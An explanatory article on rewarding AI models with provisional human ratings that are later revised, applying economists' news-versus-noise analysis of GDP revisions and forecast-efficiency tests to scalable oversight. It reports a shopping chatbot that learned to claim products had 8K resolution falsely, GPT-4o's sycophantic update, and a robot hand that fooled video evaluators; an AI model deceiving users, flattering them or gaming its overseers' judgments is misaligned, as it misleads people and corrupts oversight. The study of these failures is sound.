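# Rewarding AI against provisional human judgments that later get revised

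## Provisional judgments as a training signal

Developers train many AI models by rewarding output that an overseer approves of. The overseer may be one person, a group or another AI model, and often has to judge before seeing all the evidence. More evidence, more time or a second look can change that judgment later, but by then the model has learned from the original one.

Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and the chatbot names two. Pleased with the help, the shopper rates the conversation 5 out of 5, buys one of the two, and discovers at home that it lacks 8K resolution. The other two sets lack it too. If asked again, the shopper would rate the conversation 2. The scores are invented, but the false claim comes from an experiment. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings like the first one, and the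 chatbot told a simulated customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

They call the first rating foresight feedback, because it rests on a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the second hindsight feedback. In their formal definition, the foresight value of a conversation is the benefit to the user, averaged over what the user believes about the world when the conversation ends. The chatbot has just helped to form those beliefs. The hindsight value averages the benefit over a picture of the world that the conversation did not shape.

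Let p be the provisional judgment, the overseer's assessment when the model receives its reward, and let y be the eventual truth that p should estimate. The revision is r = y − p. For the shopper, p = 5, y = 2 and r = −3. The same notation covers yes-or-no labels. If an overseer marks an answer correct (p = 1) and it proves wrong (y = 0), then r = −1. Since p = y − r, a model rewarded with p gets the true value minus a correction that nobody has made yet. If the average correction is the same for every kind of output, the best output by p is still, on average, the best by y. If corrections average below zero for one kind, such as confident promises, the reward for that kind is too high.

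### How a rating becomes a reward

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into a usable assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The overseer's judgment enters each of these stages at a different point.

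In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable. In a classification task, the response is a label, such as "secure" or "insecure". The label is the human judgment that the model learns to reproduce, so if it later proves wrong, the model was trained to give a wrong answer.

Many qualities resist this treatment. It is hard to write down the ideal tactful reply, and people find it much easier to compare two replies than to compose one. Preference fine-tuning therefore starts from comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a single score s that accounts for the choices people made. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

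P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means people choose A about 73% of the time. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

This last property matters for provisional judgments, although Liu and colleagues do not apply it to them. An overseer who overrates all responses equally does no damage, because the excess cancels when responses are compared, but overrating only some of them can reverse a ranking. Suppose an honest answer deserves one point more than a false promise, so that a fully informed shopper would prefer it 73% of the time. If the promise looks two points better than it is until the parcel arrives, the honest answer will seem one point worse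 and win only 27% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices well will rank the promise higher, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will only increase its confidence in the wrong ranking.

In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common objective is the average score minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The number τ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may drift a long way and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". The penalty limits how far training can move the model towards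 an error in p, but it penalizes an equally large move towards y just as much.

With verifiable rewards, a program replaces the overseer and checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. The difficulty is then to make sure the check is right.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It suspected that this was one of several changes that together had weakened the main reward signal. In a shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and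 promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The decision to launch was also a provisional judgment. Users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment.

### Three meanings of eventual truth

So far y has stood for whatever the overseer was trying to estimate. It can mean at least three things, which become available at different times and may have different values for the same output.

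The most tangible basis for revising a judgment is an outcome in the world. The buyer of a television, for example, finds out within days whether it has 8K resolution. *Future-as-Label* (2026) applies this idea to forecasting by basing the reward only on how an event turned out, which nobody could have known when the model made its prediction. An AI judge that rereads the forecast lacks this advantage because it works from the same information as the forecaster. Developers can avoid some of the wait for outcomes by training on events that are already over, provided that the model sees nothing dated after the moment of prediction.

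Most outcomes take more work to obtain. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out research ideas in language processing that experts had already scored as written proposals. Each researcher spent about 103 hours on one idea, within three months. Reviewers who did not know whether an idea came from an AI or a human then scored the finished projects. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the AI's ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the humans'. In the notation above, the average revision was about −1.9 for the AI's ideas and −0.05 for the humans'. The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the humans' before execution and lower afterwards, though with so few projects the later difference was not statistically significant.

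A system rewarded on the paper scores would thus have earned the most for the ideas whose scores later fell the most. The later reviewers were partly judging the execution, though, and their scores were still opinions. Even so, at the study's rates of $20 an hour and a $600 completion bonus, each of these values of y cost roughly $2,700 in researchers' pay before any reviewing or computing, which no developer could pay for every training example.

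Where an answer can be checked, a verdict takes far less effort to get. Tests can run a program on known inputs, and a puzzle's solution can be compared with the key. The verdict often comes within seconds, early enough to serve as the reward, and p and y then coincide as far as the check is sound. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a set of programming problems whose makers had replaced the tests of an older set, partly because the old tests let too many wrong programs through. If a program passed the old tests but fails the new ones, the judgment of it has been revised, just as when a person revises a judgment.

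The remaining meaning is what the overseer would conclude after more thought, with better evidence or expert help. For an essay, a strategy or a piece of moral advice, there may be no other standard. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives three reasons why a rating may not reflect the value a person would put on an AI's behaviour. The person may see only part of the behaviour, may lack the competence to judge it, or may lack full access to their own values. The first problem occurred in an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched on video sometimes gave the hand credit when it was only in front of the ball.

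Their formal model makes the revision explicit for the first two cases. An overseer cares about certain features of what the AI did, and gives each a weight R. Let λ be the degree to which a feature is really present and ε the degree to which the overseer believes it is. The true value is the sum of λR over all features, and the feedback is the sum of εR. Lang and Forré do not write out the difference between the two, but it follows at once:

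r = y − p = Σ (λ − ε)R

For the robot hand, with a weight of 1 on "the ball is in the grip", λ = 0 and ε = 1, so r = −1. The formula holds the weights fixed, so it doesn't account for revisions people make because they have changed their minds about what they value. Better evidence about the AI's behaviour would not have prevented those revisions.

A considered judgment of this sort exists only if someone makes it, by checking an earlier judgment again with more time, evidence or expertise. The result is called an audited label. Auditing has no natural end point, since a week's audit may overturn an afternoon's. An outcome is final, but it depends partly on luck. A shopper who follows sound advice may still receive the one faulty set in the warehouse, and an overseer who thought the matter over would still approve of the advice. Whether approving it was an error therefore depends on whether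 the developer takes y to be the considered judgment or the outcome.

### Scalable oversight

These difficulties are worst in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on work that people cannot cheaply or reliably judge unaided. Two definitions of the problem are in use. The older, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines it as supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task requires.

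*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) follows the older definition and treats oversight as a matter of price. Its example is AI-written software with subtle security flaws. A quick look at such code is cheap, but a reliable verdict on its security would be extremely expensive. That verdict may also never come, since a flaw that nobody finds produces no outcome to learn from. In the paper's experiments on simple classification tasks, a good label cost a notional $1 and a weak one $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, buying only good ones worked best above about $1,000, and a mixture worked best in between. Developers with little to spend per task may therefore do well to train on provisional judgments, even when they know those judgments are poor.

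The other difficulty is that the model may know more than its overseer. Elasky and colleagues had weaker AI models judge the answers of stronger ones. In one pairing the stronger model could solve 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles and its judge 12.5%. They tested whether judges do better with debate, in which a critic first agrees or disagrees with the proposed answer. Debate helped in three of five pairings, where the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and debate made no difference. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They could count these mistakes because every task had a checkable answer. Debate is most needed for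 tasks without one, and whether it works equally well there remains an open question.

The field as a whole is in a similar position. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate against its main alternatives for AI agents in real use.

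Meanwhile, people have more and more AI work to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. Ordinary users already limit their checking. The users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) decided how closely to check based on the stakes and the time they had, and often judged only the visible result. One user would ask an agent to build something, check a few functions and carry on without reading the code. If such approvals serve as rewards, p reflects the problems people can find in a quick check.

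How much harm this does depends first on the kind of revision. A revision may add information that did not exist earlier, which economists call news, or remove an error that was there from the start, which they call noise. It would help to know whether anyone can tell the two apart in advance. It also matters what a model learns from each, and whether developers can correct for the error when they have y for only a few examples. The shopping chatbot's own words caused the shopper's mistake, and a model that can influence p may learn to do so. If a judgment has several versions, someone also has to decide which one the model should be rewarded for matching.

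## Revisions that add information and revisions that remove error

Government statisticians publish a first figure for national output around the end of each quarter and keep revising it for years. Because the old figures stay in print, economists can compare many provisional judgments with the values that replaced them. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) made this comparison in *News or Noise?* to find out what revisions consist of, and began with two extreme possibilities. A provisional figure may be a measurement of the later one with some error, which statisticians reduce by taking larger samples or correcting clerical mistakes. Or it may be the best forecast of the later figure that the available data allowed, so only new data can improve it.

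### The two models

Suppose the overseer is a faulty instrument. In the noise model, the provisional judgment is the truth plus an error e that has nothing to do with the truth:

p = y + e, so r = y − p = −e

The properties of this revision follow from variances and covariances. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no such (linear) relation. Since e is unrelated to y, so is the revision. It is related to p, however, because p contains the error:

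Cov(r, p) = Cov(−e, y + e) = −Var(e)

The minus sign means that unusually high judgments tend to come down and unusually low ones tend to go up. And because the variances of unrelated quantities add,

Var(p) = Var(y) + Var(e) > Var(y)

Provisional judgments are thus more spread out than the truth.

Now suppose that the overseer is a good forecaster. Let I be everything the overseer knows at the time. In the news model, the provisional judgment is the average of y over all the cases that look the same to the overseer:

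p = E[y | I]

Among cases that look the same, the average revision is E[y | I] − p = 0. The overseer's information fixes p, so the average revision is zero at every value of p, and Cov(r, p) = 0. Writing the truth as y = p + r then gives

Var(y) = Var(p) + Var(r) > Var(p)

Cov(r, y) = Cov(r, p + r) = Var(r)

Both signatures are the reverse of those for noise. The revision correlates with the truth and not with the provisional judgment, and the provisional judgments are less spread out than the truth. They are less spread out because a forecaster with no information does best by predicting the average every time, and the forecasts vary more as the forecaster gains information.

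An invented example illustrates the two models. In the noise model, an overseer grades two answers that deserve 4 and two that deserve 6, and carelessly scores each one a point too high or too low. In the news model, each answer starts at 5 and gains or loses a point for its visible reasoning, which the overseer grades correctly. It then gains or loses another point for something that comes to light only later.

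| Noise: p | Noise: y | Noise: r | News: p | News: y | News: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Variance: 2 | 1 | 1 | Variance: 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every revision is one point, so the size of the revisions doesn't distinguish the two overseers. But the careless overseer's 7s always come down and 3s always go up, so someone who knew this could improve the grades before any audit by moving each one halfway to 5. No such rule would help the well-informed overseer, whose 4s and 6s are as likely to rise as to fall.

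In the news columns, judging the overseer by final scores can also mislead an auditor. The answer with a final score of 7 had first received a 6, and the one with a final score of 3 had first received a 4. An auditor who examined only the best outcomes would find that the overseer had underrated all of them, even though the overseer could not have done better with the evidence available.

Yes-or-no labels fit neither model exactly. A wrong label is always too low when y = 1 and too high when y = 0, so the error depends on the truth. A label of 0 or 1 also cannot equal the average of y over similar cases unless those cases all turn out the same way, but a probability can. If an overseer gives a probability of 0.8 to each of many answers and 80% of them prove correct, the revisions are +0.2 for the correct answers and −0.8 for the others, which average zero across all the answers.

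Whether a revision counts as news also depends on whose information it is judged against. Fixler and Nalewaik (2009), in *News, Noise, and Estimates of the “True” Unobserved State of the Economy*, require only that statisticians make the best use of the data behind their own estimate, and not of share prices or interest rates as well. The same choice arises with overseers. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, AI-written research ideas lost far more of their score after execution than human-written ones. The organisers knew who had written each idea, so the revisions were partly predictable from what they knew, even if no reviewer could have done better from the proposal alone.

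### Estimates of US output

Mankiw and Shapiro studied gross national product (GNP), then the most closely watched measure of the American economy. They compared five successive Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates of its growth rate for each quarter from late 1975 to late 1982. To keep changes in definition from affecting the comparison, they used series that the agency had put on a consistent basis. Nominal growth is growth at current prices, and real growth excludes inflation. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how much each estimate varied across quarters.

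| Estimate | When the agency made it | Standard deviation, nominal growth | Standard deviation, real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 15 days before the quarter ended | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Preliminary | 15 days after | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| First revision | 45 days after | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Second revision | 75 days after | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Final | As of February 1985 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

All figures are in percentage points at an annual rate. Apart from one small dip, the spread of the estimates grew with successive revisions, as expected if revisions add new information.

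The revisions from the 15-day estimate to the final one were large, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for nominal growth and 2.2 for real growth. If the 15-day estimate put nominal growth at 5%, the 95% range for the final figure was −0.4% to 10.4%. If it showed no real growth, there was still an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2%.

Those two standard deviations allow a sharper check than Mankiw and Shapiro made. The variance of the final figure should equal the variance of the 15-day estimate plus that of the revision if revisions are pure news, or minus it if they are pure noise. For real growth, the final standard deviation should then be √(4.0² + 2.2²) = 4.6 under news or √(4.0² − 2.2²) = 3.3 under noise, and it was 4.6. For nominal growth, the two predictions are 5.3 and 3.7, and the actual figure was 5.7.

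Their own main test was a table of correlations between each revision and each of the five estimates. Half of the table compared revisions with the estimates that already existed when the agency made the revision. If revisions are news, these correlations should be zero. The other half compared revisions with the resulting estimate and all later ones, and those correlations should be zero if revisions are noise. For nominal growth, the correlations with earlier estimates were all small, and none was statistically significant, while most of those with later estimates were large. The last revision, for instance, had a correlation of 0.55 with the final figure. For real growth, that correlation was 0.44, and the overall pattern was the same but less decisive.

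If revisions are news, nothing else known at the time should predict them either. Mankiw and Shapiro tried to predict each revision from the season, the interest rate on Treasury bills, the stock market's return, the previous quarter's growth and the revision before it. With one exception, they found no reliable predictor. For many components of GNP, the 15-day estimate rested on only two of the quarter's three months of data, and the agency was evidently estimating the missing month about as well as anyone could.

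The exception was the revision between day 45 and day 75. It averaged about +0.4 points for nominal growth and +0.3 for real growth, and the previous quarter's growth helped predict it. It was by far the smallest revision, with a standard deviation of about half a point, and it did not correlate with any of the five estimates. Mankiw and Shapiro thought the predictability might be a statistical accident.

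They concluded that revisions to GNP growth behave much more like news than like measurement error. But the evidence came from only 28 quarters, and a test on so few observations can easily miss a modest pattern. They warned against making too much of the financial variables' failure to predict revisions. When they used estimates going back to 1968, some of the tests rejected the news model. They suspected that the correction for old definitions had caused this, but allowed that the agency might have improved. Other economists had predicted revisions to one component of GNP, inventory investment. Errors in the components may cancel in the total, so revisions to an overseer's overall score could likewise look like news even if the judgments behind it contain a good deal of noise.

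### Why the money stock was different

Two years earlier, Mankiw and Shapiro had run similar tests with David Runkle on the US money stock, the total of cash and certain bank deposits in the economy. In *Are Preliminary Announcements of the Money Stock Rational Forecasts?* (1984), they rejected the news model and found that the Federal Reserve's first announcements looked like true values measured with error. *Short-term Interest Rates, Weekly Money Announcements and Rational Forecasts* likewise reports that readily available information could improve on the Federal Reserve's preliminary estimate.

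Mankiw and Shapiro explain the difference by how the two agencies made their estimates. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis met before each release to evaluate and adjust the GNP figures. The Federal Reserve may have been reluctant to use discretion in estimating the money stock because it was also trying to control it. An agency that only adds up the data it has will publish the errors in them, while one that estimates the final total will discount unusual readings. Similarly, a human rater who reports exactly how good an answer looks gives a measurement, while one who also allows for how often such answers turn out worse than they look gives something closer to a forecast.

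The trouble with the money figures may have come partly from seasonal adjustment. In a 1995 study of US money data, Kavajecz and Collins could reject the news model for the seasonally adjusted series but not for the unadjusted one, which suggests that the problem lay more in the adjustment procedure than in the counting. Studies of Canadian money data gave similar results.

### Seven countries

So far the comparison has been between two statistics in one country. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, compared first announcements of a single statistic across seven large economies. The statistic was real gross domestic product (GDP), the output produced within a country's borders, and the longest records ran from 1965 to 1997. For each country they fitted a line that predicts the revision from the announcement:

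r = α + βp + u

Here α is a constant, β is the slope and u is the residual. Under pure news, both α and β are zero. Under noise, β is negative because extreme announcements are revised back towards the average.

The slope has a simple reading, although Faust and colleagues do not spell it out. Suppose the announcement is the best available estimate m plus unrelated noise e, and the final figure is m plus later news v. Then r = v − e. The news drops out of the covariance with p, which leaves

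β = −Var(e) / Var(p)

The size of the slope is therefore the share of the variance in the announcements that is noise. The table also gives the share of the variance in revisions that the line accounts for, adjusted for the number of predictors. Its last column gives the results when Faust and colleagues corrected each announcement with a line fitted only to earlier quarters.

| Country | Data from | Slope β | Share of revision variance predicted | Mean squared error, before and after correction |
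|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1979 | −0.64 | 62% | 0.34 → 0.23 |
| United Kingdom | 1965 | −0.52 | 52% | 1.30 → 0.62 |
| Japan | 1970 | −0.41 | 42% | 0.59 → 0.38 |
| Germany | 1979 | −0.48 | 40% | 1.16 → 0.74 |
| Canada | 1965 | −0.39 | 27% | 0.64 → 0.47 |
| France | 1987 | −0.24 | 7% | Record too short |
| United States | 1965 | −0.10 | 2% | 0.29 → 0.31 |

By this reading, about half the variance in British announcements was noise. Britain announced that output had fallen by 4.7% in the first quarter of 1971. The fitted line for Britain has a constant of 0.44, so it predicts a revision of 0.44 + 0.52 × 4.7 = 2.9 points, to a fall of about 1.8%. The later figure was a fall of 1.2%. The line was fitted with hindsight, but the corrections in the last column were made without it and still cut the British error by more than half. The improvement was statistically significant only for Britain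 and Japan. In the United States, where there was little noise to remove, the correction made the estimates slightly worse. Faust and colleagues had to assume that final figures become available after a year, which is optimistic.

In the late 1990s, British statisticians published on average 26 days after the end of the quarter, against 56 days for the seven countries together. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans took only 30 days. Output can be measured by what firms produce, what people spend or what they earn, and Faust and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the British practice of, roughly, publishing the production figure first and reconciling it with the others later. Even if all three figures are compiled honestly and are equally accurate, each contains some error, so the best estimate would be less extreme than the raw production figure. Similarly, a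 reviewer who scores an essay on style before checking its facts may be conscientious and still produce predictable revisions.

Some of the predictability had sources other than extreme announcements. British growth was revised up by an average of 0.3 points a quarter, more than a full point at an annual rate. In Japan, the last figure before a national election was later revised down by about 0.3 points more than other figures were. This effect was only marginally significant. It appeared mostly in investment, so the cause may have been firms postponing projects until after the vote rather than political pressure on statisticians.

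The mixture can also change. In the last ten years of the data, the line no longer predicted Canadian or American revisions, perhaps because the statisticians had improved or because 40 quarters are too few to tell. Faust and colleagues also cite work by Croushore and Stark on US consumption, in which revisions during the first year behaved like news while later ones were weakly predictable, so one judgment can evidently go through both kinds of revision in turn.

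Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that revisions to major US economic statistics, not only output, were large compared with the original variables, did not average zero, and were predictable from information available at the time of the first announcement. The news model may still be a fair approximation for total US output, where Faust and colleagues found that revisions were only slightly predictable. But the model describes how people produced a particular series in a particular period, so a developer cannot assume it applies to a new group of raters.

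### Separating news from noise within a revision

Most revisions, then, are mixtures of news and noise, and one version of each judgment is not enough to tell how much is news. Fixler and Nalewaik show this with two measures of US output: GDP, which adds up spending, and gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up earnings. In principle they are equal, but their growth rates often differ. Earlier researchers treated the differences as noise and so gave less weight to the more variable measure. If the extra variation is news, that measure deserves more weight, because it contains information that the steadier one lacks. Fixler and Nalewaik prove that suitable assumptions about the mixture can justify any relative weights.

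The same problem arises with any two raters. If one uses the whole scale and the other gives nearly everything a 5, the first may be careless or better informed, and the spread of the scores alone is not enough to tell which.

Revisions can help settle whether the variation in GDI growth that GDP growth doesn't share is information or noise. Early estimates of GDI growth had almost none of this variation, and it appeared as statisticians revised them. If those revisions brought in better data, as the agency's procedures suggest, the extra variation is largely information. Fixler and Nalewaik used this evidence to reject the assumption that it was pure noise.

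Jacobs and van Norden (2011), in *Modeling data revisions*, turned the idea into a general method. Theirs is a state-space model, which describes how quantities that nobody observes develop over time and how they combine into the figures that people do observe. Let pᵢ be the i-th version of a judgment. Then

pᵢ = y + νᵢ + ζᵢ

or truth plus news plus noise. The news term νᵢ is the information still missing from version i, with a minus sign, and ζᵢ is the measurement error in that version. The truth y can have its own dynamics, so that growth in one quarter depends partly on growth in the quarter before. Errors can also spill over from one quarter to the next. The method does not require that anyone ever observes y, whereas researchers had commonly assumed that a few revisions were enough to reveal it.

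News and noise can be separated because they behave differently from version to version. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions. The noise in one version is unrelated to the truth and to the noise in any other version. The missing news is related to the truth, and it shrinks with each version because information stays in once it has been added.

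A stripped-down case without the dynamics shows how this works. Imagine that an overseer grades the same large set of answers after an hour, a week and a month. Let m be what the overseer could know after an hour, n the news of the following week and n′ the news after that, all unrelated to one another:

p₁ = m + ζ₁

p₂ = m + n + ζ₂

p₃ = m + n + n′ + ζ₃

The only thing p₁ and p₂ share is m, so their covariance equals Var(m). In the same way, the covariance of p₂ and p₃ equals Var(m) + Var(n). Say that Var(p₁) = 5, Var(p₂) = 7, Cov(p₁, p₂) = 4 and Cov(p₂, p₃) = 6. Then:

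- the noise in the one-hour grades has variance 5 − 4 = 1;
- the news that arrived during the week has variance 6 − 4 = 2;
- the noise in the one-week grades has variance 7 − 6 = 1.

The revision from p₁ to p₂ has a variance of 4, half from news and half from noise, including noise added by the second grading. Without the one-month grades, we would know only that the variances of the week's news and the noise in the one-week grades add up to 3.

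Jacobs and colleagues apply the same logic to GDP and GDI by comparing the number of variances and covariances in the data with the number of unknowns in the model. With one version of each measure, there are five variances and covariances for six unknowns, so the model has no unique solution. With two versions there are 14 for ten unknowns, and with four versions there are 44 for 18. They also prove that two versions can be enough for a single series. That proof also uses the dependence of each quarter on the last, and it assumes that no more news arrives after the second version.

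The condition on noise is hard for human judges to meet. If an overseer misunderstands the task in the same way after an hour, a week and a month, the misunderstanding is part of every covariance, and the method treats it as truth. Extra versions let a researcher allow for some correlation between errors, but detecting an error that is identical in every version requires a measure of y with different errors, however many versions there are.

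Applied to US data from 2003 to 2014, the model attributed most of the revision in the spending measure to news and most of the revision in the income measure (GDI) to noise. This is compatible with Fixler and Nalewaik's result, which ruled out only that the variation in GDI was entirely noise.

The mixture of news and noise also determined how much weight the earlier versions received. When Jacobs and colleagues assumed that revisions were pure news, their estimate of true growth put 98% of the weight on the 24th and latest release of the spending measure. When they also allowed for noise, that release received 28%, the 12th release 29%, and the earliest income figure 26%. A later judgment has its own errors, and if these are unrelated to the errors in an earlier one, an average of the two can be closer to the truth than either.

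## Testing whether a judge's revisions can be predicted

Economists call a judgment efficient if nothing known when it was made could have predicted its later revisions. They have built several tests of efficiency, mostly for people who forecast inflation or growth, and AI researchers have recently begun to run them on language models. Every test requires a record of the judge's views on at least two occasions, but the tests differ in what they use to predict the change.

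### Predicting a revision from the judgment

In the simplest test, a researcher records the provisional judgment p for a large set of outputs, has the judge reassess a random sample once with more time or evidence, and computes each revision r. The researcher then fits the line that Faust and colleagues fitted to GDP announcements, r = α + βp + u, in which α and β are both zero for an efficient judge. If β = −0.3, an answer scored two points above average loses 0.6 points more on review than an average one. If β is positive, the first judgments were too close to the average, so high ones tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. If β is zero but α is positive, the judge was too harsh on everything at first.

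The answers to recheck have to be chosen at random. If people recheck only answers that drew complaints, most revisions will be downward regardless of the judge's habits. Mistakes in the second judgment matter less if they are unrelated to the first, because they add scatter without shifting the slope. The test still can't detect a mistake that the judge makes both times.

The same regression can include anything else that was known at the time. Mankiw and Shapiro, for example, included interest rates and past growth. For a rater of AI output, the natural candidates are the length of the response, the model that wrote it and the time the rater spent. A reliably nonzero coefficient on length would mean the rater systematically gives long answers too much or too little credit.

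### Predicting a revision from the one before

When a judge answers the same question several times, a researcher can test the judge's efficiency without knowing the true answer. The economist William Nordhaus proposed recording successive forecasts of one fixed target, p₁, p₂ and p₃, and checking whether the second revision, p₃ − p₂, correlates with the first, p₂ − p₁. The judge already knows the first revision when giving p₂, so if the judge is efficient, the correlation should be zero.

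A positive correlation means the judge responds to evidence too gradually. Suppose new evidence justifies raising an estimate from 50 to 70, but the judge goes to 60 and later to 65. The revisions are +10 and +5, and anyone who had seen the first could have guessed the direction of the second. A negative correlation means the judge overshoots and then backs down. Carelessness also produces a negative correlation, because an accidentally high p₂ makes the first revision too large and the second too small. A judge who is both slow and careless could therefore pass the test, because the two effects can cancel out.

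*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) applied tests of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and also found that forecasters were slow to absorb new information. The pattern fits a dislike among forecasters of large, sudden changes, which can look inconsistent. Reviewers who have recorded a score may feel the same reluctance.

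A related regression, which does use the truth, predicts the error that remains after the last revision, y − p₂, from that revision, p₂ − p₁. A positive slope means the judge moved too little, because the truth lies further in the same direction, and a negative slope means the judge moved too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) introduced this test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* and found widespread under-reaction in American and international data on professional forecasters and others.

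That result does not show that the individual forecasters were slow. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react to their own news while the consensus forecast under-reacts. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose two forecasters are predicting y = a + b, where a and b are unrelated, equally variable and zero on average. Both start from a forecast of zero, then one learns a and the other learns b. If each forecasts what their evidence warrants, the average forecast is (a + b)/2 and so is its error, which gives a slope of 1. If each instead over-reacts by 20%, forecasting 1.2a and 1.2b, each individual slope falls from 0 to about −0.17, but the slope for the average is still 0.67 because neither forecaster has seen the other's evidence. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the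 Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* recounts that Coibion and Gorodnichenko similarly attributed their results to limited information, not irrationality.

Developers who average several raters' scores face the same problem. The average may seem to react too slowly to new information even if every rater overreacts to it, so developers have to run the test on each rater separately.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

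Someone whose opinion keeps swinging should be learning something. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this intuition into a test for judges who state probabilities.

Take a yes-or-no question, and let pₜ be the probability that the judge gives to "yes" at step t. Augenblick and Rabin measure the judge's uncertainty as pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the squared change, (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)². For a rational judge, the average of the next probability, given everything known now, is the present one: E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Expanding the square gives the expected movement:

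E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − 2pₜE[pₜ₊₁] + pₜ² = E[pₜ₊₁²] − pₜ²

The expected fall in uncertainty is

pₜ(1 − pₜ) − E[pₜ₊₁ − pₜ₊₁²] = pₜ − pₜ² − pₜ + E[pₜ₊₁²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − pₜ²

Expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty at every step, so their totals over any number of steps are also equal. If the judge eventually learns the answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty. If the judge starts at even odds, that is 0.25, however the evidence arrives.

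Consider a judge who starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.4 and then learns that the answer is yes.

| Step | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 → 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The judge moved more than twice as much as expected, but a rational judge will sometimes do that. Suppose two-thirds of the questions that reach 0.8 go straight to 1, the rest drop to 0.4, and 40% of those that drop end in yes. Then 0.8 and 0.4 are both exactly right. Of 15 questions that reach 0.8, ten go straight to 1 with a total movement of 0.13 each, three drop to 0.4 and end at 0 with a movement of 0.41 each, and two follow the path in the table with a movement of 0.61 each. The average is (10 × 0.13 + 3 × 0.41 + 2 × 0.61)/15 = 0.25, which equals the expected movement.

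A single path can count against a judge only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational judge who starts at even odds has less than a 5% chance of moving by more than 2.69 in total. A single path can never show that a judge moves too little. In practice, researchers subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement on each of many questions and test whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. A rational judge who starts each question at even odds and learns the answers would take about a dozen questions to reach that total.

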